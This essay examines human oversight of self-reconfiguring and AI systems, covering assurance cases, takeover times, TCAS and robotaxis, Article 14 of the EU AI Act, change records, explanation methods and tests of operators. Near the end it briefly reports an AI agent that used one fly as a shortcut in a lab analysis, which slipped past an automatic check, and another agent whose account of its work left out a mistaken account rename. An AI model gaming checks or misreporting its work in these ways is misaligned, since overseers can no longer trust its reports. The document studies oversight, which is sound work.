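Where no list of safe configurations exists, someone or something has to judge new ones while the system runs. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for this called ENTRUST. It is based on the assurance case, a document that safety engineers use to argue that a system is fit for its purpose. An assurance case divides a large claim, such as "the system meets its requirements", into smaller claims until each is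 supported directly by evidence such as a test or a proof.

Under ENTRUST, engineers complete part of the assurance case before launch. For instance, they can prove that the managing software never gets stuck. They leave gaps for claims that depend on the configuration, and the system fills them in again after every reconfiguration.

Calinescu and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated underwater vehicle that has three sensors. The vehicle must take at least 20 accurate measurements for every 10 metres it travels, and its sensors may use no more than 120 joules over that distance. It starts at 2.8 metres per second with sensors 2 and 3 on, each taking four measurements a second. Sensor 3 then slows to one a second. The vehicle covers 10 metres in about 3.6 seconds, so it can now take only 18 measurements over that distance, which is too few even if all of them are accurate.

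The managing software responds by checking 147 combinations of sensors and speeds. It discards those that break either limit and chooses the best remaining one by weighing energy use against speed. It selects sensors 1 and 2 at 3.2 metres per second, makes the change and adds the results of its checks to the assurance case as evidence.

The checks took less than 1.5 seconds in total, or under 10 milliseconds per configuration. At that speed, checking the 13,500 configurations of the health-care application described earlier would take more than two minutes, and each check also becomes slower as a system grows. Calinescu and colleagues considered their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

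They suggest that auditors could use the updated cases to see why the system was in a given configuration, and that operators could use them to endorse major changes before those changes take effect. They did not test either use with people.

A person cannot check 147 configurations better than the software can, so an operator asked to approve its choice can probably contribute most by questioning its assumptions. Diemert and Weber analysed a similar underwater vehicle and described a case in which its stored model of how speed affects accuracy is wrong, so the software picks too high a speed and collects bad data. The software's conclusion would be false even if each of its checks came out correctly. An operator who knew that the sensors had performed badly at that speed last week could catch the mistake if the display showed the assumption.

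The evidence on approval fatigue suggests that operators will stop reading proposed changes if they have to approve every one. A sensible rule is to ask them only about changes outside the range people have already approved.

How risky it is to ask a person also depends on what the system can do while it waits. An aircraft in a dive can't wait for an answer, but both test systems can. If the underwater vehicle finds no suitable configuration within two seconds, it reduces its speed to zero and waits for its sensors to recover or for new instructions. The second test system, which trades currencies, skips its orders in the same situation.

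### Giving people only the decisions they have time for

In several countries, including Germany and Britain, engineers have designed nuclear plants so that safety does not depend on anything operators do in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. During that time, automatic systems have to shut the reactor down and cool it by themselves.

The rule doesn't stop operators from acting sooner, so it can't protect a plant from their mistakes. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency pumps automatically started sending water to the reactor. Within about five minutes, operators cut the flow back because they wrongly believed there was too much water in the system, and about half of the core later melted. To prevent this kind of mistake, a designer also has to give the automatic protection priority over manual commands for a time, which is a much bigger step than making manual commands unnecessary.

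A calculation shows why half an hour makes such a difference. Suppose that a team takes a median of 10 minutes to diagnose a fault and respond, and that about two-thirds of its responses take between 4.5 and 22 minutes. If the times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, the team's chances of responding in time are:

| Time available | Chance of responding in time |
|---|---|
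| 5 minutes | 19% |
| 10 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 92% |
| 60 minutes | 99% |

If a fault does its damage in five minutes, h cannot exceed 19%, however good the team's decisions are. Designers can raise h by making the team faster or by making the system survive longer without help. Making the system survive longer is often easier, but it requires more automation, which can have its own faults.

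Drivers of automated cars have seconds instead of minutes to intervene. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over. The averages for different conditions ranged from under a second to almost 20 seconds. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels nearly 100 metres in 2.7 seconds. Drivers may also put their hands on the wheel before they understand the traffic around them.

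UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in a motorway lane, allows for this. When such a car signals its driver to take over, it must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds. If the driver doesn't respond, it must bring itself to a stop. Like the nuclear rule, but on a shorter timescale, this requires the car to operate without help for as long as a person might reasonably need.

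If nobody answers in time, the outcome depends on the system's default. A designer who expects late answers should therefore compare the harm of making a wrong change with the harm of failing to make a needed one when choosing between what Baum and Laux call a gate and a switch. A cloud platform might delete customers' data only after a person agrees, but add servers unless a person objects.

### Settling conflicts beforehand

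On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working collision-avoidance systems (TCAS), which communicate so that when one tells its pilots to climb, the other tells its pilots to descend.

Both aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet. About 43 seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich noticed the danger and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's pilots followed the controller. He repeated his instruction without knowing what instructions TCAS had given either crew. The aircraft collided at just under 35,000 feet.

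The aircraft would probably have stayed apart if both crews had obeyed TCAS or both had ignored it. In the first case, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended. In the second, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,000 feet below the Boeing. They collided because the crews followed different plans, so a clear rule about which instructions to follow would have helped, even if it had favoured the less reliable source.

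German investigators found that the rules on this point were incomplete and partly contradictory. International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. A controller who knows that a crew is following TCAS must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

It makes sense to give TCAS priority in this case because it has up-to-date information about both aircraft, coordinates its instructions to them, and handles a single, urgent problem. The controller knows more about the surrounding traffic but has no time to use that knowledge. The 737 MAX's MCAS software also acted quickly and had a narrow task, but it could act on one faulty sensor and kept counteracting the pilots' inputs. Priority therefore has to depend on the quality of the software's information as well as on how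 fast it acts.

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the US Air Force's F-16 fighters uses another arrangement. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map and, if a crash is imminent, rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not getting in the pilot's way second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up. This keeps needless interventions rare, so pilots have little reason to switch it off.

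The pilot can still override the system, so a conscious pilot has the last word. But if the pilot does nothing, the software acts. In 2016, a student pilot in Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive. The Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014.

This reverses the usual arrangement, in which a person supervises the software. It suits cases where the person is usually right but occasionally incapacitated. A cloud platform could treat its engineers the same way by letting them make any change except one that would delete the last working copy of a database.

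### Making it safe to step in

Operators who do not know the system's current configuration do the least damage with interventions that are easy to undo or that work in any configuration. Designers can provide one such intervention by building a fallback, a simple configuration that engineers have tested beforehand. To switch to it, an operator only has to recognise that something is wrong.

Calinescu and colleagues verified before launch that the underwater vehicle's software would always set the speed to zero if its analysis took more than two seconds. They also recommend starting a system in its fallback, so that it is safe before its first adaptation. Diemert and Weber note that the fallback can itself go wrong, for example if the software triggers it too late or the parts that carry it out don't respond. Tests should therefore cover the whole sequence, from the alarm to when the system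 reaches the fallback.

A fallback may also be safe only in some conditions. An underwater vehicle with its speed set to zero can still drift in a current and run into terrain, one of the hazards Diemert and Weber list. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, which is normally sensible after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

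Stopping is dangerous whenever people depend on the system to keep working. A ventilator can't stop while a patient needs it, and an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. A nuclear reactor still produces roughly 6% of its full heat just after shutdown, so it needs cooling long afterward. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's taxis waited for confirmation, which seemed cautious, but some of them blocked the streets. In such cases, the fallback has to be a reduced service, such as fixed ventilator settings or a slow drive to somewhere out of the way.

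Operators may also need to freeze the configuration while they work out what happened. A freeze has to cover every program that can change the system. Reddit's engineers had switched off their autoscaler, but another tool switched it back on. The freeze should not block changes that keep people safe, and it should end automatically or remind somebody that it is still on. If a web shop's configuration is frozen in the morning with three servers running, the shop could fail under the evening's traffic.

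Taking changes one step at a time makes mistakes easier to reverse. An operator who is unsure about a repair can try it on one server and watch the result before repairing the others. The FDA asks manufacturers whether they will have criteria for returning devices to a previous version if an update goes badly. But going back is also a change and can fail. Knight Capital's staff made matters worse by removing new code from seven servers, because the old code underneath was causing the trouble. Engineers should test the return to an earlier version as carefully as they test the update. Some actions, such as sending a payment or giving a drug, cannot be reversed, which is a good reason to require a person's approval for them.

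### When to take the controls away

Removing a person's controls is reasonable if the system does less harm without them and can reach an acceptable fallback by itself. Driverless taxis provide the best evidence on whether cars meet these conditions.

Waymo and the insurance company Swiss Re compared claims against Waymo over 25.3 million driverless miles with the claims they would expect for human drivers in the same areas. They found nine property damage claims instead of the expected 78, and two injury claims instead of 26. Although Waymo took part in the study, the difference is large enough to be strong evidence that its software drives more safely than the average person.

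But it does not answer the question about controls, which requires comparing the same car with and without a person ready to take over. A 2020 Waymo study comes closer. Over 6.1 million miles in Arizona, mostly with trained drivers supervising the software, Waymo's cars had 18 collisions or other contacts. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over and found 29 more contacts. The drivers therefore seem to have prevented up to 62% of the contacts (29 out of 47). Their net effect also depends on any contacts that their takeovers caused.

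These drivers were paid to watch the road, and the software has improved since. A passenger looking at a phone would prevent far fewer collisions. Suppose that a modern robotaxi makes one dangerous mistake every million miles, and that a passenger with a steering wheel would correct half of these mistakes but also grab the wheel needlessly once every 1,000 miles. Over two million miles, the passenger would prevent one crash and intervene needlessly 2,000 times. If more than one of those 2,000 interventions caused an equally bad crash, the car would be safer without the wheel. These figures are invented, but they show that needless interventions could make the car less safe even if very few of them caused a crash.

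Most of the evidence comes from driverless cars that still have steering wheels. Zoox, which Amazon owns, has built a taxi without a steering wheel or pedals. In August 2025, the US road-safety regulator exempted Zoox's vehicles from standards that assume a human driver, so that the company could demonstrate them on public roads. The exemption lets Zoox gather evidence but does not establish that a car is safer without controls.

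Gathering that evidence takes a long time if the aim is to measure deaths. American drivers have about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. If a fleet has the same rate r, its chance of driving N miles without a fatal accident is e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when

N = 3 / r ≈ 275 million miles,

a figure that Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation published in *Driving to Safety* (2016). A hundred taxis that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need 55 years to cover that distance. Regulators will have to rely on more common events, such as injuries, and accept some doubt about whether they predict deaths.

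People can still oversee a car that has no manual controls. A German law of 2021 requires a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch it off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to take responsibility for journeys with no driver. Passengers in many robotaxis can also ask the car to pull over. The car then chooses where to stop, so passengers can intervene without knowing what the software is doing.

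An aircraft that has no acceptable way to fail without a pilot should keep the pilot's controls, even if pilots sometimes make things worse.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

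Article 14 does not yet apply. The Act's general starting date was originally 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules for high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products already covered by certain EU safety laws, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

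The Act leaves cars and aircraft to their own legislation, so Article 14 will not determine whether cars need steering wheels. The amendment treats machinery similarly. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the European Commission can instead add requirements for high-risk AI under the existing machinery law.

Article 14 gives providers some flexibility with the systems it does cover. It does not require a person to approve each action, and oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it. A provider could reasonably meet it with a range of changes approved in advance, a supervisor who watches for unexpected behaviour, and a tested fallback. The words "safe state" are helpful because a button that stopped a system in the middle of a dangerous manoeuvre would not comply.

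Article 14 contains no explicit exception for a system that has passed de Lemos's point of no return, where even a well-designed override would do more harm than good. A provider could argue that an override would not be "appropriate and proportionate", the Act's condition on the overseer's abilities, but would need evidence from the actual system. Few providers measure needless interventions, so few could produce that evidence.

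Article 14 is strictest about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Adding a second person made no significant difference in Skitka's experiment, but separate checks may work better if neither person knows what the other has decided.

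## Showing operators what has changed

Under Article 14, overseers should notice when a system behaves unexpectedly. They can do that only if they know what to expect, which in a self-reconfiguring system depends on the current configuration. De Lemos's operator lacks this knowledge because the display shows only a snapshot. Cleland-Huang and colleagues found the same difficulty with their emergency drones, because a static picture goes out of date while people read it and decide what to do. The researchers conclude that the display should also show what the machine did earlier and what it plans to do.

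Much of the snapshot problem is therefore a display problem, which designers can do something about. After a reconfiguration, an operator needs to know:

- the current configuration, including any changes still under way
- what has changed since the operator last looked, and why
- what the system will do next, and when
- which interventions are now unsafe.

Designers are most likely to forget to show how a change affects the operator's own controls. *Model-Based Explanation for Automated Decision Making* (Garlan, 2021) lists six questions that a system's explanation should answer, covering its goal, its plan, the results it expects, the alternatives, its reasons for rejecting them, and what would follow from different priorities. None of the six is about the operator's controls. An operator may understand why the software moved a shop's orders to another database and still not realise that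 a familiar button now does damage.

If a system has a fixed list of configurations, engineers can find the unsafe interventions beforehand by applying Diemert and Weber's hazard analysis to each button in each configuration.

### A shop that has changed three times

Suppose the software running a web shop has reconfigured the shop three times in 20 minutes and kept this record. The times and figures are invented.

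| Time | Reason | Change | Next step | Unsafe for now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Pages took 0.9 seconds to load, above the 0.75-second limit | Started the fourth and last web server | Stop it when traffic falls | Nothing |
| 14:10 | Database A was 95% busy | Moved product pages to database B, a live copy of A | Move them back when A is quieter (cancelled at 14:21) | Shutting down B |
| 14:21 | A stopped responding | Made B the main database, which records all orders, and restarted A | Copy the missing orders to A, then share the load at about 14:40 | Sending orders to A |

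At 14:25, an operator without this record sees that pages are taking one second to load. All four web servers are running. Database B is 97% busy, while A is healthy and idle. The operator last checked the configuration in the morning, when A was the main database, so the obvious repair is to send orders back to A.

The shop takes 30 orders a minute, so the four minutes of orders missing from A come to 120. Slow pages are losing the shop two orders a minute, or 30 by 14:40. If A were up to date, switching to it would save those 30 orders. Because it isn't, switching would save 30 but make the shop lose track of 120, a net loss of 90. By the earlier formula, the operator should switch only if more than 90 / (30 + 90) = 75% sure that A is up to date. A green light beside A could easily make an operator that confident.

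An operator with the record knows that A is out of date and leaves it alone. The record also shows that no more web servers are available and that the software will relieve B by itself in 15 minutes. The best choice is probably to turn off product recommendations until then, which reduces the load on whichever database is serving them.

Shorter displays would work less well. If the screen showed only the latest change, a trivial adjustment at 14:24 would hide the one that matters. Comparing the morning's configuration with the current one would show that B had replaced A, but might not show the gap in A's data, because the gap isn't part of the configuration. The operator needs to see both the comparison and anything the changes have left unresolved.

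Operators also need time to read the entries. If each takes 10 seconds, a system that changes once a minute takes up a sixth of the operator's time, and one that changes six times a minute takes up all of it. Designers can leave out changes that don't affect what the operator should do, such as the new web server at 14:02. For nuclear plants, Idaho National Laboratory has considered both keeping operators informed about the inner workings of automation and letting fail-safe automation run unseen so that they can attend to other things. Letting automation run unseen is reasonable for changes that are safe in every condition, but it would be a poor choice for the change at 14:21.

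### Storing the history

Ordinary monitoring tools do not always keep the history that operators need. A series of readings can show that a database became busier, but not which servers had started to use it. A database of connections shows what each server uses, but usually only at the current moment. *History-Aware Explanations*, by Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, combines both kinds of record in a temporal graph database, which stores a system's parts and their connections as they change. To save space, it stores a new version of a part only when that part changes. It can also hold simulated alternative timelines, so that engineers can compare what happened with what might have happened.

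Their design adds three components to the MAPE-K loop. The first takes data from the loop's monitoring, analysis and planning steps and links each decision to the system's goals and to the observations behind it. It also records whether the software or a person made the decision. The second lets people search this history for patterns over time. The shop's operator could ask, for instance, when A last recorded an order or how often the software has moved product pages this week. Answers come as text, graphs or a yes or no. The third lets people change the system's priorities or choose a particular action.

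A change history contains only the changes reported to it. When Puppet restarted Reddit's autoscaler, even a complete record of the autoscaler's decisions would have given no warning, because the restart was not one of them. Every program that can change the configuration, and everyone who changes it by hand, has to write to the same record.

Parra-Ullauri and colleagues make the controls fully available only to a person who meets the conditions in the operator model of Cámara and colleagues, which are opportunity, willingness and capability. This could keep confused people from using dangerous controls. It could also lock out the only person on duty if the software assesses them wrongly, so an emergency fallback should probably be exempt. In their demonstration, an expert in self-adaptive systems used the design to find explanations and steer a system that manages mirrored data across servers.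 This shows that the design works for someone who knows such systems well and has time to write queries, but not that it would work for an operator in the middle of an outage.

### Displays that adapt to the operator

Cleland-Huang and colleagues also extend the MAPE-K loop, but their version monitors the operator. The system records the operator's goals, workload and response times as well as its own state. Its analysis step produces the views of past and planned actions, and its planning step shares results with the operator, who can take part. During execution, the system requests the operator's help when its confidence is low. It also displays an estimate of how reliable its decisions are in the current conditions.

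They organise the design around eight "teaming factors" from earlier research on how people and machines work together. Two of these, observability and predictability, cover most of what the shop's change record contains. Others involve directing people's attention to critical problems and letting them redirect the machine. They also warn of a "tug-of-war" when a person and a machine follow competing plans, as the 737 MAX pilots and MCAS did. Displaying the machine's next step helps because the operator can see the conflict before acting.

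One of their suggestions creates a new version of the snapshot problem. If an operator's responses slow down, the system might change the type and frequency of its alerts. This could relieve an overloaded person, but the display would then be reconfiguring itself too, and a quiet screen could mean either that nothing has happened or that the software is sending fewer alerts. The display should therefore show its own current settings, and the system should never adjust certain alerts.

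### Explaining a policy that nobody wrote

The shop's record can include reasons because its software follows rules that engineers wrote. Other systems learn by trial and error which actions earn the highest score, a method called reinforcement learning. This produces a policy, usually stored in a neural network, that picks an action for each situation but contains no readable reason for its choice.

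*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) describes software that explains such policies with "what if" examples. For a given decision, the software looks for a situation in which the policy would have chosen differently. The researchers tried it on a five-station simulation of New York's bike-sharing scheme. The policy takes 38 measurements as input and moves up to ten bikes at a time from one station to another. From an explanation, the operator might learn that the policy would have sent the bikes elsewhere if station 4 had been fuller.

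The policy's goal is to maximize a score that falls by 100 for each bike a station is short and by 0.01 for each bike moved, so one missing bike counts as much as moving 10,000. An operator who knew only this goal could understand why the policy moves bikes so readily, but not why it sent eight to station 4 this morning.

Gajcin and colleagues compared four explanation methods on 100 decisions where the choice of action mattered most. All four found an alternative situation for 99% of the decisions. The fastest method produced each explanation in under a millisecond after about 16 hours of training, but 18% of its alternatives were impossible, for example because a station held more bikes than it had room for. The other three methods search through actions in the simulator. They need no training and produced only possible situations, but took an average of 35, 71 and 191 seconds per explanation.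 The slowest method's alternatives differed from the real situation in the fewest details, which should make them easier to understand.

For a system that keeps learning, the fast method's 16 hours of training may be the bigger problem. The method learns from records of one policy's behaviour, so it would presumably need retraining whenever the policy changes. If the policy changed once a day, the explanations would describe the previous day's policy two-thirds of the time. The slower methods don't have this problem, but they are better suited to reviewing yesterday's decisions than to helping an operator who has to act within a minute.

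### When an explanation is worth the wait

An explanation that takes three minutes can do more harm than the mistake it helps to prevent. In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) set out a way to decide when to give one. They describe each explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its drawbacks, which include the delay and the chance that the operator judges badly after reading it. A model checker, the kind of program that Cámara and colleagues used, then calculates whether explaining improves the expected result.

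The example of the web shop operator who missed a reconfiguration shows how this can work. Suppose each change waits while the operator reads, waiting loses the shop 0.002 orders a second, and the shop's other figures are the same as before. The reading times and the effects on h and f are invented.

| Explanation | Reading time | h | f | Net benefit | Net benefit if waiting loses ten times as much |
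|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 seconds | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| One-line summary | 5 seconds | 0.45 | 0.07 | −0.25 | −0.34 |
| Change record | 30 seconds | 0.60 | 0.05 | +0.045 | −0.50 |
| Record with rejected alternatives | 120 seconds | 0.65 | 0.04 | +0.014 | −2.15 |

The fullest explanation leads to the best decisions, but the change record gives the best result because reading it takes a quarter of the time. When waiting loses ten times as much, the one-line summary gives the best result of the four. Even with that summary, the operator does more harm than good, so the shop would do better to let the software act alone or give the operator a way to intervene that loses less. A system that compared explanations only with each other would not detect this.

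In general, an explanation that changes h by Δh and f by Δf is worth giving if

qBΔh − (1 − q)CΔf > loss from waiting.

Explaining a change to operators helps a lot when they are confused and the change could do serious harm, but hardly at all when they already know what the explanation contains. In *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security*, Garlan and Schmerl (2020) therefore base the decision to explain on what the system knows about the operator's capability and on the cost of producing the explanation. A beginner who can't act on an explanation gains nothing from it, even though beginners might seem to need explanations most. The gain is probably largest for people who have enough training to use the information but have lost track of recent events.

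Li and colleagues use the example of the news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which somebody floods a site with requests to make it unusable. The operator can make physical changes that the software cannot, so the planner can choose to explain the situation to the operator as well as use technical remedies. It might explain while traffic is still manageable and skip the explanation when time is short. *Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) later applied the approach based on content, effect and cost to a realistic industrial control system.

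These models can choose the right explanation only if somebody supplies accurate values for how it affects the operator. In the table, a change record that reduced f to 0.06 instead of 0.05 would have a net benefit of −0.05. Differences in f this small are hard to measure in people.

The same research group uses statistical methods to shorten explanations, according to SoS-VO's *Spotlight on Lablet Research #37*. The methods find the few factors that really influenced the choice of plan, so that an explanation can leave out the rest. The group also built xGames, a tool that lets operators explore a system's defence against an attack and ask "why", "why not" and "what if". Letting people ask saves time for those who already understand. But an operator who wrongly believes that database A is up to date has no reason to ask about it, so the system should automatically report anything that makes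 a usual intervention unsafe.

### Warning people before they are needed

Advance notice can move some of the delay to a time when it does no harm. In their paper on preparing people for tasks, Li and colleagues study operators whom a system interrupts with an unexpected job. A message lets the operators find out what the job involves before it begins. The paper's example is a delivery operation in which people and robots move goods together. The planner decides whether to send a notice, and in what form, based on the operator's training, the state of the system and the chance that the operator will ignore the message.

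A simplified version of the decision needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that the job actually arrives, a the chance that the operator pays attention to the notice, G the gain from being prepared, and I the cost of the interruption. The notice is worth sending if

paG > I.

Suppose the shop's software has a 50% chance of needing help with a database each time it sends a warning, the operator reads 60% of warnings, and being prepared saves 10 orders. A warning then saves 3 orders on average, so it is worth sending if the interruption loses the shop 2. If false alarms have led the operator to read only 30% of warnings, the average saving falls to 1.5 orders and the warning does net harm. Sending too many warnings can therefore make it harmful to send ones that would otherwise be useful.

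An operator warned 30 seconds ahead can learn what the job is, but won't have the time that Bainbridge's operators took to get a feel for the process. Earlier warnings give people more time, but p is usually lower because it is less certain that the system will need them.

### Explanations that inform and explanations that reassure

An explanation may help people tell right actions from wrong ones, or it may just make them more willing to accept whatever the system does. Microsoft's *Local explanations*, a page of guidance for designers, warns that explanations can overwhelm people with information or make a system look more capable than it is.

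In signal detection terms, a reassuring explanation raises the operator's threshold for intervening without improving sensitivity. When only one change in 100 is harmful, this can seem to work, because the web shop's original operator does more good by intervening less. But if the software broke down and 20% of its changes became harmful, an operator whose reluctance cut needless interventions from 5% to 1% would save about 6.5 orders per change instead of 11.6. A company that judged its explanations by their results during normal running would therefore keep the ones that do the most damage in a breakdown.

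The study Garlan presents gives some reason for optimism. Participants received a set of priorities for travel time, safety and not disturbing people, then judged whether a robot's planned route through a building was the best one for those priorities. In half of the 48 scenarios it was not, because the robot had different priorities, which participants could not see. Fifty people saw only the plan and its expected results. Another 49 also saw an alternative and the robot's reason for rejecting it, for example that a route one minute faster would double the expected collisions.

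The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). Someone who would be right 60% of the time without an explanation would be right about 85% of the time with one. Explanations also raised participants' confidence by 0.42 points on a five-point scale. Participants without explanations tended to agree with the robot, so in this study the lack of an explanation led to misplaced trust.

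The explanations were true, and they probably helped because they gave participants facts to compare with their own priorities. A robot with a faulty map would have explained its route just as fluently, and participants could not have detected the error. The increase in confidence is an average over all answers, so some participants may have become more confident in wrong answers. The study also used a fixed set of puzzles and a robot that never changed how it planned.

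More information can make an overseer less likely to accept a correct action. The AI overseers that Chen and colleagues tested rejected more correct restaurant recommendations when they saw a detailed account of the checks behind each one. Designers can't assume they know whether an explanation will make people or machines more or less willing to accept an action, so they have to measure reactions to both right and wrong actions.

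### Accounts that do not match what happened

A record of what a program did is easier to trust than an account of why it did it. Ehsan and Riedl (2020) note that a generated explanation need not show precisely how a model works, since its purpose is to give people useful, accessible information. A simplified reason is harmless if it leads the operator to the right decision, but dangerous if the operator uses it to look for a fault, because it may leave out the faulty part.

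The problem is especially serious for AI agents that can describe their own work. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that such descriptions do not reflect the process that produced the output. The agent that renamed its account "Alex Turner" reported only that it was waiting for a reply, whereas the chat system's log of account changes would have shown the mistake immediately. The part of the system that carries out a change should therefore write the record, and the agent's explanation should appear beside it under a separate label.

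Even a faithful record can mislead if its evidence is old. In the AWS outage, an entry such as "list is newer: yes" would have been true when the slow enactor checked but false by the time it acted. If each reason came with the time of the observation behind it, an operator could at least see that the software was about to act on an old observation. Better still, the software could repeat the check just before acting.

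If a sensor is wrong, the record will accurately show a sensible response to a situation that does not exist. Even a good display therefore can't replace a separate source of information, such as the Qantas captain's standby instruments.

### How far the methods have got

Few systems can yet explain their own reconfigurations. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 studies of explanation in AI and self-managing systems, selected from searches of four research libraries. Only 24 described systems that explain their own behaviour while running, which is how the paper defines self-explaining. Of these, 11 were concepts and 13 had been developed further.

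They rank the 13 methods on a scale from 0 to 5. At Level 1, an explanation is available on request. At Level 2, the system recognises on its own that its behaviour needs explaining. Level 5 would explain past, present, future and hypothetical behaviour to every audience. Five methods reached Level 2 and none went higher. Tailoring explanations to different people, which starts at Level 3, existed only in theory.

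By this standard, a stored history is not self-explaining, because it records events without explaining them. Beyer and colleagues think such methods would need relatively little extra work to qualify. The ranking doesn't measure how useful a method is to an overseer. The shop's change record would score low, yet it prevents the loss of 120 orders, which a fluent explanation would not do if it left out the gap in A's data.

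The survey gives no figure for how many methods researchers have tested on people. Many of the researchers it covers preferred scores that a computer can calculate, because trials with people are slow, expensive and hard to organise. These scores measure qualities such as accuracy, completeness and readability, but an explanation can have all of them and still not help an operator choose the right button. According to Gajcin and colleagues, controlled studies have found that "what if" explanations improve people's understanding of learned policies, but researchers had applied the technique only to simple settings such as grid puzzles and Atari games.

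Evaluation was also the most common topic proposed for future work, named in 22 of the 105 studies. Beyer and colleagues found no accepted standard for evaluating explanations, and none of the self-explaining methods had been tested for robustness, that is, whether explanations stay stable when conditions change slightly. Operators of a self-reconfiguring system would rely on that stability, because they compare each explanation with the last to see what has changed.

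## Testing whether the oversight works

Even with a good display, operators may miss faults or step in needlessly. A company can measure how often this happens by presenting them with a mix of faults and harmless changes, then counting the faults they miss and the harmless changes they act on. Such a test takes a lot of work, so it is worth checking first that the operators have a realistic chance of succeeding.

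### Checking that oversight is possible

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions for effective oversight. Causal power means the overseer can change what the system does, so an overseer whose stop button is broken lacks it. Epistemic access means knowing enough to see the risk and choose an action that reduces it. Self-control means being able to pay attention, decide and follow through. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. A personnel manager who must catch a hiring system's unfair rejections but also invite only the best-looking candidates may have conflicting intentions.

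*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, lists four components for overseeing AI agents: knowledge of what the system can do, observation of what it is doing, control over how it works, and timely intervention when it fails. The table compares the two lists and adds a quick check for each condition.

| Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Quick check |
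|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Control and intervention | Try the controls in each configuration, on a copy of the system |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge and observation | Ask operators at random moments which configuration the system is in |
| Self-control | No counterpart | Look at shift lengths and the queue in the busiest hour |
| Fitting intentions | No counterpart | Find out whether anyone loses pay or standing by stopping a change |

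Separating knowledge from observation is useful because training improves knowledge, while a better display improves observation. But the longer check is safer, because a tired operator with a bonus for fast approvals could have all four of Passi and Singh's components and still approve everything.

One of Passi and Singh's cases shows how an overseer can miss a faulty method by not observing an agent's work. A biology laboratory asked an AI agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had worked. An overseer who saw only the answer would have approved it,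 and might also have approved a later answer based on an unusual fly.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. If any of these is missing, the company should provide it before measuring anything.

### Running the test

1. Write down which changes count as harmful and what the operator should do about each.
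2. Prepare at least 60 faults and several hundred harmless reconfigurations, including some that look wrong but are right.
3. Make sure that no inserted fault can do real damage, for example by showing the operator a change that the software will not carry out.
4. Insert the cases in random order during ordinary shifts. Tell staff that tests take place, but not when.
5. Record whether the operator detected each fault, how long they took to act and whether the action worked. For harmless changes, record any needless intervention.
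6. Run the same cases without the operator.

Detection and successful action need separate records because failures in each have different remedies. Teaching operators to notice more faults achieves little if they act too late. These records supply the values of h and f in the net-benefit formula.

The right action may depend on the operator's role. In a hiring example from *Keeping an Eye on AI*, one person can disregard the AI's rating of a single applicant, while others can stop the software. Without a written rule, nobody could say afterwards whether a person who disregarded one rating had done enough.

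*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, recommends pairing a verified correct version with a copy that contains one known error. It also compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to look for errors. An operator test should include the neutral instructions, because operators aren't told when a real fault occurs. Dissanayake and colleagues varied the order of faulty and correct code between participants, so that practice and tiredness did not favour one kind of task.

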